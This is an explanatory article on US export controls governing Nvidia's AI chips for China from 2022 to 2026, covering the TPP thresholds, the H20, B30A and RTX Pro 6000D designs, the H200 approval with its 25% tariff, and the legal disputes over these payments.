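# Nvidia's chips for China, 2025–2026: the B30A, the RTX Pro 6000D and the H200 approval

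## US export rules and the chips Nvidia sold to China before August 2025

Nvidia is an American company whose chips most AI developers use to train and run large models. Since 2022 the US government has restricted which chips Nvidia may sell to China. In 2025 the company designed reduced versions of its newest chips for Chinese buyers, the B30A and the RTX Pro 6000D. That December President Donald Trump instead allowed exports of the H200, an older but still powerful chip, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. The designs and the decision both followed from export rules written in 2022 and 2023 and from a deal in the summer of 2025 over the H20, a much weaker chip.

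The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules and grants export licenses. A license permits the shipment of a controlled product to a foreign buyer and can carry conditions. BIS reviews some applications case by case, on their merits, and others under a presumption of denial, which means it normally refuses them. In 2023 it chose a presumption of denial for the strongest AI chips going to China, so the license requirement was close to a ban.

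The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) justified its first rule on AI chips on military grounds, arguing that China was using advanced computing to improve the speed and accuracy of its military decisions. A year later, BIS added in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that AI models trained on such chips could help design weapons of mass destruction and conventional weapons, guide hypersonic missiles, support cyberattacks and extend surveillance. The agency also said that it did not want to undercut American technology leadership or interfere unduly with ordinary trade. Most of the later disputes over Nvidia's chips are about how much weight to give these aims relative to the military ones.

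### How the rules measure a chip

BIS needed a number that would separate the chips it worried about from the rest. Since October 2023 that number has been total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of "multiply-accumulate" steps the chip can perform per second, in trillions. In each step the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, which is most of what a neural network does. The formula includes a 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already count that way, so in practice TPP is the advertised figure multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in the larger of the two numbers multiplied. Many chips work at several bit lengths, and the highest result counts. To reach a TPP of 4,800, a chip needs 300 trillion operations per second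 at 16 bits, or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

A limit on TPP alone has an obvious hole. A buyer could get many small chips, each under the limit, and connect them. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the area in square millimeters of the chip's logic silicon (only silicon made with modern, non-planar transistors counts). A small chip that does a lot of computing for its size scores high. The two measures together give these thresholds:

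| Tier | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Upper | 4,800 or more | any |
| Upper | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A chip falls into a tier if it meets the criteria in any one row. Data-center chips in the upper tier need a license. For the lower tier, the 2023 rule let exporters ship to China without a license if they notified BIS first and BIS did not object within 25 days. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt from these controls if their TPP is below 4,800, a provision meant mainly for consumer products.

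None of the four rows covers memory or how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. The 2022 rule had included a test of that speed, called "interconnect bandwidth", but BIS dropped it when it introduced performance density (National Law Review, 2023). BIS had training in mind, and raw computing power is a reasonable measure for that. It is a worse guide to how well a chip runs a finished model, as Nvidia's next chip for China showed.

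### The A800, the H800 and the H20

Nvidia designed each of its China chips to comply with the export limits in force at the time. On August 26, 2022, the US government told the company that it was restricting exports of the A100 and H100, then Nvidia's leading data-center chips, according to a timeline by Gamers Nexus. The rule that followed in October applied only to chips that combined high computing power with fast interconnects, so Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, which had the same computing power but slower connections. The Bureau of Industry and Security then concluded that chips just outside its limits could train AI models nearly as well as the restricted ones. The thresholds it set in 2023 covered both the A800 and H800, according to Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly report to investors. For its next China chip, the H20, Nvidia cut the computing power and kept the bandwidth.

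Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20's speed as 148 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 296 trillion at 8 bits. Multiplying 148 by 16, or 296 by 8, gives a TPP of 2,368. That is less than half the 4,800 threshold and only 32 points below 2,400, where the first row of the lower tier begins.

The H20's TPP of 2,368 is still above 1,600, so its density matters too. To stay under 3.2, a chip with that TPP needs more than 740 square millimeters of silicon. The H20 uses the large die (a single piece of silicon) of Nvidia's Hopper generation, which measures about 814 square millimeters and gives the chip a density of roughly 2.9. Wccftech reported from a benchmark entry that only 78 of the die's 144 processing blocks were active. Using so large a die for a modest amount of computing suggests that Nvidia designed the chip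 to fit the regulation.

Nvidia did not reduce the H20's memory. The chip has 96 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, which is stacked and mounted beside the processor, and can move 4.0 terabytes of data a second to and from it. Its NVLink, the fast connection that lets many Nvidia chips work on one model, runs at 900 gigabytes a second.

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read through the model's stored parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each takes up 70 gigabytes. An H20 can read that much about 57 times a second, so a single user gets at most about 57 tokens a second. Each token takes about two operations per parameter, or 8 trillion operations a second at that rate, which is under 3% of what the chip can do at 8 bits. The processor spends most of its time waiting for memory,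 as would one several times faster.

This case favors the H20 most. A company serving many users at once can read the parameters once and apply them to everyone's request, which uses more of the processor's computing power. Processing long prompts and training models also take a lot of computing, where the H20 is weak. But people noticed the chip's advantage at once. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2023), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote in November 2023 that one of three new chips for China would run language models over 20% faster than the H100, which the US had barred from China. They were presumably describing the H20, the only one of the three with high-bandwidth memory. Chiao (2023), in *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*, likewise pointed out that the new thresholds left room for a chip with little computing power and fast data transfer.

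### The April 2025 license requirement

On April 9, 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it now needed a license to export the H20 to China, including Hong Kong and Macau, and to other countries under a US arms embargo. The requirement also applied to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in any of those places, wherever they took delivery. In a filing that month, Nvidia (2025) disclosed that the requirement also covered any other chip achieving the H20's "memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof".

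To sell a chip in China without a license, Nvidia now had to limit the chip's memory and interconnect speeds as well as its TPP. The company's filing gave no figures for the new limits. A chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth of 4.0 terabytes a second, or its NVLink bandwidth of 900 gigabytes a second, plainly needed a license, but the filing did not specify how far below those speeds a chip had to stay to avoid needing one.

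Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia AMD Face New Restrictions on Chip Exports to China* (2025) reports that, according to Nvidia, the government cited a risk that Chinese users would put the chips in a supercomputer or divert them to one. The government later said the requirement would last "for the indefinite future". The requirement also applied to the MI308, the equivalent chip from Nvidia's American rival AMD.

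Nvidia disclosed the requirement on April 15 and warned of charges of up to $5.5 billion, as Nellis and Freifeld of Reuters reported in *Nvidia faces $5.5 billion charge as US restricts chip sales to China*. The final charge was $4.5 billion, for H20s it could no longer sell and supplies it had committed to buy. Nvidia (2025) reported H20 sales of $4.6 billion, about a tenth of its revenue, for the quarter that ended on April 27, even though the requirement came more than two weeks before the quarter closed.

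### The July reversal and the 15% deal

Three months later, in July, Nvidia announced that the government would let it resume H20 sales and that it hoped to start deliveries soon (Freifeld, 2025). Fortune (2025) linked the reversal to the truce in the US-China trade war. The H20 still needed a license, but the government was now willing to grant one and began reviewing applications in late July.

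On August 10, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that the two companies had agreed to pay the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales in China to secure their export licenses, citing a person familiar with the agreement. Trump confirmed the deal at a press conference the next day and said he had first wanted 20%, according to an Associated Press story that Fortune published as *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025). On the $4.6 billion of H20s that Nvidia sold in the quarter to April, the payment would have been $690 million.

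The arrangement had few terms beyond the percentage. In its quarterly report at the end of August, Nvidia told investors that US officials had "expressed an expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but that the government had published no regulation to that effect. The company also warned that a request for a share of revenue could expose it to lawsuits, raise its costs and help competitors who did not have to pay. The Associated Press was already asking whether the Constitution allowed such a payment.

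### Beijing's response

Nvidia needed China's acceptance as well as Washington's permission to sell the H20. On July 31 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain whether the chip contained "backdoors", hidden means by which an outsider could track it or switch it off (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia denied that its chips had any. In its quarterly report, it attributed the suspicion to US bills that would require special features in exported chips. These proposals to keep control of the chips after sale gave Beijing a reason to distrust them.

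Chinese pressure against buying the H20 grew in the days around the 15% deal. On August 10, Free Malaysia Today's *Beijing says Nvidia’s H20 chips not safe for China* (2025) reported a commentary that called the H20 "neither environmentally friendly, nor advanced, nor safe" and reminded buyers that they could decline it. On August 12, Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) described notices that Chinese authorities had sent to a range of companies over several weeks. The notices discouraged use of the H20, most strongly for government and national security work. Officials were also asking technology companies why they needed to order H20s when they could buy Chinese chips, according to a Financial Times report that Asia Times summarized.

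The reports on the notices relied largely on unnamed sources and described guidance and awkward questions rather than a formal ban. A Chinese company could still have placed an order, but it would have had to explain the order to its government and count on the US not changing the rules before the chips arrived.

The environmental complaint also had some basis. A Chinese agency had endorsed data-center standards for computing performance per watt and per unit of memory bandwidth, and Nvidia told investors that such standards might keep customers from using some of its products. The H20 was especially weak on the second measure because the US export thresholds had led Nvidia to give it little computing power for its memory bandwidth.

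The US government granted the first licenses in August, for sales to some of Nvidia's Chinese customers. On August 27, Nvidia said on its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that it had not shipped any H20s under those licenses. In its results, released the same day, Nvidia (2025) reported that it had sold no H20s to customers based in China in the quarter that ended on July 27, but had sold about $650 million worth to a single customer outside China. It also told investors that it might be unable to create a competitive product for China's data centers that the US government would approve.

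## The B30A and the RTX Pro 6000D

In August 2025, Nvidia told investors that it might not find a competitive chip the US would approve for China. It was already working on two chips for that market, both from Blackwell, the generation after the H20's Hopper. The B30A was a powerful data-center chip far above the US export limits, and Washington blocked it. The RTX Pro 6000D was much weaker and fit within the limits, but Beijing told Chinese companies not to buy it.

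### The B30A

Nvidia confirmed little about the B30A. *Nvidia working on new AI chip for China that outperforms the H20* (BNN Bloomberg, 2025), a Reuters report published on August 19, 2025, cited two people briefed on the matter, who warned that US approval was far from guaranteed. Three days later, reporters in Taiwan asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the chip. He said that he was offering China a data-center product to follow the H20, that the decision was up to the US government and that Nvidia was in talks with it, according to Kurtenbach's *‘It’s up to, of course, the United States government’* (2025). The B30A's specifications came from unnamed people and from what analysts could infer from the B300, Nvidia's flagship.

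The B300 joins two large dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The B30A was to have one die and four stacks, so its specifications would be about half the B300's. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia could be readying B30A accelerator for Chinese market* put the B30A's speed at 7.5 petaflops (7,500 trillion operations a second) at 4-bit precision. The B30A and B300 prices below come from *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), a report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that opposed the sale. The H20's price comes from Reuters.

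| | H20 | B30A (reported) | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Memory | 96 GB | 144 GB | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 4 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Total processing performance (TPP) | 2,368 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Power | 400 W | 700 W (uncertain) | 1,400 W |
| Price per chip | $10,000–12,000 | about $22,500 | about $53,000 |

The B30A's TPP is 7,500 × 4 = 30,000, almost 13 times the H20's and more than six times the upper-tier threshold of 4,800. Tom's Hardware wrote that the chip would still meet US export controls, but this is inconsistent with the figures it published. BIS would normally have refused a license for such a chip, so Nvidia needed the administration to make an exception.

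The B30A has the same memory bandwidth as the H20, so it would be hardly any faster at answering a single user, but it would be much faster at training and other work where the H20 is weak. Reuters' sources put its performance at up to six times the H20's, well below the 13-fold difference in TPP. Numerical precision may explain part of the gap, because the B30A reaches its highest TPP with 4-bit numbers, which the H20 does not handle natively, and a lot of training still uses longer ones.

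Nvidia risked little by designing the B30A. According to Tom's Hardware, the chip could use a cheaper packaging process than the B300 because it had only one die and four memory stacks, and a very similar chip had earlier been rumored for the general market. The Institute for Progress noted that Nvidia could shift production between the B30A and the B300 depending on what the U.S. government decided.

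Companies train large models on thousands of chips working together, and the B30A was to keep NVLink, so a Chinese company that could not buy a B300 could buy two B30As instead. Halving the chip would therefore not halve what its buyers could build, but it would raise their costs. The Institute for Progress calculated the extra cost in three parts.

- **Servers.** Much of a server's cost does not shrink with the chip. Judging by H20 and H200 servers, the institute put an eight-chip B30A server at $293,000 and an eight-chip B300 server at $530,000. Two of the smaller servers therefore cost about 1.1 times as much as one of the larger.
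- **Networking.** Twice as many chips need about twice as much equipment to connect the servers.
- **Energy.** The institute assumed that a B300 server draws 2.4 times the power of a B30A server, so two B30A servers would use about 0.8 times the energy.

In a typical training cluster, by the institute's figures, servers account for 71% of the cost, networking for 19% and energy for 10%. The total is then:

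0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 ≈ 1.24

A Chinese lab would pay about 24% more than an American one for the same peak computing power and memory bandwidth. The energy figure is the least certain, because the institute borrowed the ratio of 2.4 from the H200 and H20. If two B30As drew as much power as one B300, as the tentative figures from Tom's Hardware imply, the premium would rise only to 26%. Networking matters more, because a larger cluster can need an extra layer of switches. If that tripled the networking cost instead of doubling it, the premium would be about 43%. Tom's Hardware also noted that Nvidia might reduce the number of NVLink connections, which would slow large clusters in a way that peak figures do not measure. A well-funded company or a government willing to subsidize it could pay any of these premiums, so the number of B30As that Washington approved for export would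 have mattered more than the speed of each one.

### The RTX Pro 6000D

Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D mainly for inference, which means running finished models. It uses GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, instead of HBM. GDDR7 sits on the circuit board around the processor and needs no advanced packaging. CP24's *Nvidia’s new RTX6000D chip for China finds little favor with major firms* (2025), a Reuters story, gave the chip's memory bandwidth as 1,398 gigabytes a second, just below the limit of 1.4 terabytes a second in the April 2025 restrictions. At that bandwidth, it can read 70 gigabytes of model parameters about 20 times a second, compared with 57 times for the H20.

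The RTX Pro 6000D cost around 50,000 yuan ($7,000), roughly 60% to 70% as much as an H20, but had only 35% of the bandwidth. Two people with knowledge of purchasing discussions told Reuters that some large Chinese companies had decided not to order it. They said samples ran slower in tests than the RTX 5090, a gaming card that the US had barred from China but that gray-market dealers there sold for less than half the price. Chinese technology companies also had reason to hold off because they were waiting to see whether their H20 orders would go through and hoping that Washington would approve the B30A.

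Analysts had expected much stronger demand for the RTX Pro 6000D. JPMorgan forecast in August that Nvidia would produce about 1.5 million of the chips in the second half of 2025, worth $10.5 billion at $7,000 each. In July, Morgan Stanley had predicted 2 million. Asked about the weak demand, Nvidia said that the market was competitive and that it offered the best products it could. One of Reuters' sources said that shipments began in the week of September 15.

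That same week, the Cyberspace Administration of China told companies including Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). The Financial Times had reported the order first, naming ByteDance as well. Both outlets relied on unnamed people because the regulator had not published its decision, but Bloomberg had its own sources. The order they described concerned this one chip, although the Financial Times initially wrote that it covered all of Nvidia's AI chips. The newspaper then removed the word "all", as Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) noted in a correction.

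Before the regulator's order, several companies had indicated that they would buy tens of thousands of RTX Pro 6000Ds. That fits with the reports of weak demand, because even 90,000 chips would have brought in only about $630 million, a small fraction of what JPMorgan's forecast implied. The order went further than the pressure over the H20 that summer, because the regulator was now telling companies to cancel purchases. Huang responded that the US and China had "larger agendas to work out", according to Reuters' *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases* (2025).

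Nvidia designed the RTX Pro 6000D to satisfy US rules, which also made the chip easy for China to refuse. The Institute for Progress considered two explanations for the refusal. Beijing may have wanted to push its companies toward Chinese chips, or may have been holding out for the B30A.

### What B30A sales would have done to the US lead

The Institute for Progress published its report on October 25, 2025, when Washington was reportedly considering B30A sales. The institute measured computing power in B300 equivalents, counting two B30As as one B300. It expected US companies to produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Chinese companies 167,000. It assumed that American buyers would get three quarters of the US chips that did not go to China, and that buyers in partner countries would get the rest.

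With no exports and no smuggling, the US would gain about 5.17 million B300 equivalents during the year, 31 times China's 167,000. In a second scenario, China buys 26% of the chips Nvidia had been planning to make, which matches China's share of Nvidia's revenue before the 2022 controls. That would add about 1.13 million B300 equivalents to China's supply, or some 2.26 million B30As, cutting the US lead to four to one. If chipmakers could not raise production to meet the extra demand, Chinese purchases would also leave fewer chips for everyone else, and the lead would be 3.3 to one.

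| China's access to US chips in 2026 | US lead if supply can grow | US lead if supply is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| None, and no smuggling | 31× | 31× |
| Exports banned, 4% of US output smuggled | 11.7× | 11.2× |
| China buys 26% of Nvidia's planned output | 4.0× | 3.3× |
| China buys 45% of Nvidia's planned output | 2.4× | 1.7× |
| All US chip companies sell heavily to China | 1.6× | China leads by 1.1× |

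Tim Fist, one of the authors, told Reuters that allowing any meaningful quantity would be "functionally ending the export control regime", as *Nvidia Blackwell Chip Sales to China Would End US AI Lead* reported. The arithmetic partly supports him, because China's own production is so small that only 300,000 B30As would nearly double its supply for the year and cut the US lead from 31 times to about 16 times.

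The fall from 31 to four still makes the critics' case look too strong, because it compares B30A sales with a ban that nobody evades. The report estimated that smugglers would get 4% of US output to China if enforcement stayed poor. Compared with that scenario, sales would cut the US lead from 11.7 to four. The ratios also cover only the chips each country would acquire in 2026. The report put the existing US advantage in AI supercomputers at about five to one, so a year of sales at four to one would have eroded it slowly, while a well-enforced ban would have widened it a great deal. The report also assumed that Chinese companies would be allowed to buy the B30A, although Beijing had ordered them a month earlier to cancel their orders for the RTX Pro 6000D. It predicted that such bans would be short-lived, since China could not make enough chips to do without Nvidia's.

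Supporters of the sale argued that it would slow the growth of Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, by taking away customers. The Institute for Progress answered that Huawei was limited by how many chips it could make. Estimates of its 2026 output ranged from 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents, at most about 2% of the US total, and export controls on chipmaking equipment kept it from making more. The institute also expected Beijing to reserve part of the market for Chinese chips whatever Washington allowed.

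Nvidia declined to comment on the report when Freifeld of Reuters asked. The company argues more broadly that shutting American chips out of China hurts the US. When the White House moved to block the B30A in November, Huang said the decision could let China pull ahead in AI, according to The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip*. A year later, Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told the Senate Banking Committee that the US is best served when the world's AI runs on American technology. He added that America should always get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

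By that standard, most B30A sales would have been acceptable. The US stays ahead of China in eight of the institute's nine scenarios, though sometimes narrowly. Nvidia and its critics disagree about how large a lead the US needs, and over what period. Huang's claim is about whose technology China will depend on later, so it cannot be tested with the institute's count, which covers only 2026 chips. Nvidia has offered no comparable estimate to support the claim.

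### Trump's statements on Blackwell

Trump first suggested allowing a reduced Blackwell on August 11, 2025, at the press conference where he confirmed the 15% deal on the H20. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that he called the H20 obsolete and said he might allow a reduced Blackwell. The Sun's *Trump considers allowing Nvidia to sell AI chips in China* quoted him as saying "30% to 50%" would be taken off. He ruled out the full version, claiming that no other country would have it for five years. Half a B300 would be a 50% cut, the largest in the range he gave. The Institute for Progress estimated that a Blackwell with a 30% cut would have had about 17 times the H20's computing power.

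Chinese companies and Nvidia's critics then waited for Trump's meeting with China's leader, Xi Jinping, in South Korea on October 30. Trump had said he might bring up Blackwell. Afterwards he told reporters that he and Xi had discussed chips but not Blackwell.

In November he took a firmer line. The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) quotes him as saying "We will not let anybody have" the most advanced chips "other than the United States." On November 6 The Information, a technology news site, reported that the White House had told other federal agencies it would not permit sales of the B30A. The report cited three unnamed people, according to ARY News' *US to block Nvidia's sale of scaled-down AI chips to China* (2025). Nvidia had already given samples to several Chinese customers. A spokesperson responded that the company had "zero share" of China's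 market for data-center computing and included none in its forecasts.

Pakistan Today's *US to block Nvidia’s sale of scaled-down AI chips* reported that Nvidia was reworking the B30A in the hope that the administration would reconsider its decision. But by November 7 the company was saying that it had no active talks about selling Blackwell to China, according to de Sa-Mota's *Trump Trade* (2025). A month later, Trump announced that he would allow the H200, but he left out Blackwell.

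Trump and Xi met twice more in the following year without changing that. Their talks in Beijing in May 2026 ended with nothing signed (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). When Xi came to the White House in September, the two leaders agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), and their governments extended the trade truce by two months. They left technology restrictions for later negotiations (*Five key takeaways from Trump's summit with Xi Jinping in Washington*, 2026).

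Trump reopened the subject in a Fox News interview from Shenzhen on November 18, 2026, saying he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years because the company would have something better by then, according to *Trump says Nvidia could sell Blackwell chips to China in three years* (2026). Eleven days later a reporter asked whether China should have Blackwell, and he said no. Times of Oman's *Trump praises Nvidia CEO Huang, rules out China getting Blackwell chips* (2026) also quotes him as saying that two new Nvidia chips would soon make Blackwell obsolete.

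The two answers are compatible if the second was about the present. On that reading, Trump would keep each generation of chips from China until Nvidia had replaced it, and the B30A was unacceptable in 2025 because it was a Blackwell chip, however much Nvidia had cut it down. Trump may not be the one to decide whether China eventually gets Blackwell chips, because his term ends in January 2029 and by November 2026 Congress was negotiating over a bill that would ban their sale to China.

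## The H200 approval, its conditions and the 25% payment

On December 8, 2025, Trump announced on Truth Social that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China and other countries. Trump (2025) wrote that the United States would receive 25% and that Xi had "responded positively". He had discussed the decision with advisers for weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025). AMD, Intel and other American chipmakers would get the same terms. TRT World's *Trump says US will allow Nvidia H200 AI chip shipments to China* (2025) reported that the most advanced US chips stayed restricted, which ruled out Blackwell and its successor, Rubin.

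Trump blamed the Biden administration for making companies spend billions on "degraded" products that nobody wanted. But Chinese companies had wanted at least one of them, the H20, and Trump himself had suggested a reduced Blackwell four months earlier. Approving the H200 was still a change of approach, because Nvidia had designed it for the general market. China would now get an older chip with its full performance instead of a newer one with parts disabled.

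The post did not explain what the 25% was a share of, or which law allowed the government to collect it. The government answered these questions in mid-January 2026 with a BIS rule on licenses and a presidential proclamation on tariffs. Both took effect on the same day.

### What the H200 can do

The H200 has 141 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory and can move 4.8 terabytes of data a second to and from it. It performs 989.5 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16 = 15,832. That is about 6.7 times the H20's and more than three times the upper-tier threshold of 4,800.

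For a single user of a language model, the H200 is only slightly better than the H20. It can read 70 gigabytes of parameters about 69 times a second, compared with 57 for the H20. Its advantage is much larger when many people use the model at once. With the same parameters loaded, the H200 has 71 gigabytes free for the working data that each user's request needs, compared with 26 on the H20, and it has far more computing power to process those requests together. The extra computing power also helps with training.

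The H200 has about half the reported TPP of the B30A, though the gap would be smaller in training that uses numbers longer than 4 bits. The H200's memory is 20% faster than the B30A's.

### The January 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had reviewed applications to sell the H200 to China under a presumption of denial. On January 15, 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* introduced case-by-case review for chips below limits on both total processing performance (TPP) and memory bandwidth.

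| | H20 | H200 | B30A (reported) | Limit for case-by-case review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPP | 2,368 | 15,832 | 30,000 | below 21,000 |
| Memory bandwidth | 4,000 GB/s | 4,800 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | below 6,500 GB/s |
| Memory | 96 GB | 141 GB | 144 GB | none |

BIS and the other agencies that review applications can still refuse a license for a chip below both limits. An application without the required certifications is still subject to the presumption of denial. BIS expected the change to bring in about 100 more applications a year.

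The applicant has to do the following:

- Report how many of the chips it has shipped to American customers for use in the United States. The rule's summary also restricts the policy to chips that were already on sale there when BIS published it.
- Certify that the exports will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, and that making chips for China will not take factory capacity away from similar or better chips for American users.
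- Show that the total TPP of the chips it exports to China and Macau will be no more than half the total TPP of the same model shipped to American customers since its launch.
- Confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence, nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons use, and that no barred company or organization will take part in the sale or use the chips remotely.
- Obtain the buyer's description of how it screens its own customers, and describe the physical security at the site.
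- List any intended cloud customers from China, Russia, Iran and five other places. If the buyer rents out computing power, the applicant must also verify that nobody will transfer the weights (learned parameters) of models trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without permission from BIS.
- Have an independent American laboratory test a sample from every shipment, in the United States, before export.

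The volume cap allows large exports of a chip that sold well in the US. If American customers had bought a million H200s, Nvidia could send 500,000 to China, a third of the combined total. Chips that Nvidia sold in the US long before the rule also raise its limit. The cap applies to each model separately, so sales of AMD's equivalent, the MI325X, would not count against Nvidia's limit. The rule does not limit the total computing power that China may buy.

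The supply conditions are harder to meet. In January 2026, Dong pointed out in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them* that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, uses the same manufacturing processes for the H200 and Nvidia's newer chips, and that its capacity is severely constrained. Nvidia could easily certify that selling H200s already in a warehouse would not reduce the supply for American buyers. For a new production run, it would have to show that TSMC could not have used the capacity for Blackwell chips bound for the US.

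Enforcing the limits on use depends heavily on what Chinese buyers disclose about themselves. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the relevant parts of the certifications. *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, doubts that the agency has the resources to enforce such rules. The laboratory test only confirms that a chip's computing power, memory and connections are no better than the application stated, so a chip could pass and still end up in a military data center.

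### What the rule means for the B30A

The B30A's memory bandwidth is well within the new limit, but its TPP of about 30,000 exceeds the TPP limit by more than 40%. An application to export it to China would therefore still face a presumption of denial.

Nvidia could get the B30A under 21,000 by cutting its computing power by slightly more than 30%, but the new chip would still fail to meet the volume cap. The cap is half of the volume sold to American customers, so a model that Nvidia has never sold to them cannot meet it. This rules out case-by-case review for any chip that Nvidia designs only for China, unless it finds American buyers for it too. The rule thus disfavors the kind of "degraded" products that Trump complained about, although BIS justified the cap as a way to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States.

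### Chinese companies' data centers abroad

The policy covers only buyers located in China or Macau. A company headquartered in China that wants H200s for a data center in another country still faces a presumption of denial. A Chinese cloud company could therefore have a better chance of getting the chips in Shanghai than in Singapore. BIS did not explain this difference. It gives Chinese companies a reason to put their H200s in China, where US officials have less access to them.

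In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule on rented computing power. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presented it as a way to stop companies from getting around the export limits through data centers in third countries. An exporter now needs a license if it knows that its chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides Chinese companies with computing power above a total TPP of 12 million, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A data center would reach that total with 758 H200s.

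### How the government collects the 25%

The government collects the payment as a tariff when the chips enter the United States. Trump imposed it on January 14, 2026, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president "adjust" imports that threaten national security. His proclamation, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (White House, 2026), applies to two narrow groups of chips. One has a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second, which fits the H200. The other has a TPP between 20,800 and 21,100 and is presumably meant for the MI325X, since the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026) names both chips.

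These groups are much narrower than the range of chips that BIS will now consider. The older H100, for example, has the same computing power as the H200, but its memory bandwidth is below 4,500 gigabytes a second, so Nvidia could apply to sell it to China under the new policy without owing the tariff.

TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so chips bound for China would not normally pass through the United States, but the January rule forces them to. BIS still applies a presumption of denial to shipments that go to China directly from abroad, and the required test has to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States. US law treats foreign-trade zones, where companies can store and handle goods before paying duty, as outside that territory, so Nvidia cannot avoid the tariff by testing the chips in such a zone and sending them on.

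A single H200 would travel as follows, assuming for illustration that it has a customs value of $20,000:

1. TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan, and Nvidia applies to BIS for a license to sell it to a named buyer in China.
2. The chip enters the United States. None of the exemptions for American uses applies to it, so the importer pays a tariff of 0.25 × $20,000 = $5,000.
3. A laboratory tests a sample from the shipment, and Nvidia sends the results to BIS.
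4. Nvidia exports the chip to China and cannot reclaim the $5,000. Companies that re-export imported goods can often get their duties back, but the proclamation excludes such refunds, as the law firm Gibson Dunn noted.

Under the 15% deal, Nvidia would have paid $1,500 to $1,800 on an H20 priced at $10,000 to $12,000. That payment was a share of revenue, while the 25% tariff is a percentage of the chip's value at import. If Nvidia imported a chip valued at $20,000 and sold it in China for $25,000, the $5,000 tariff would be 20% of its revenue. The proclamation also covers products that contain such a chip, so if Nvidia imported H200s already built into servers, the tariff would apply to the value of the whole server.

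The payment is small relative to US government revenue. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reported that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter ending October 25, 2026. If those were all H200s with a customs value equal to their sale price, the tariff brought in $600 million. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had estimated that the payment would raise $6.5 billion, which would be only 0.13% of US tax revenue. Raising that much at 25% would require $26 billion in chip sales, more than ten times what Nvidia sold in that quarter.

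### The legal objections

The Constitution's Export Clause forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Supreme Court reads the clause broadly and has struck down even a tax on insurance for export shipments. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that the 15% payment on the H20 was surely a tax the clause forbids. The government may charge exporters for services it provides, but the fee has to match the service. A percentage of sales is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a license application.

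The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its authority, separately bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a license application. This is the simplest objection to the 15% deal, because Nvidia was to pay in return for its licenses. Trump had said that if he was going to allow the sales, he wanted Nvidia "to pay us as a country something", as Dong quotes him. The government's best defense on the Export Clause was that H20s went to China from Taiwan and so had never left an American state. The Supreme Court has not settled whether the clause covers such shipments, and that defense does not apply to the ban on fees.

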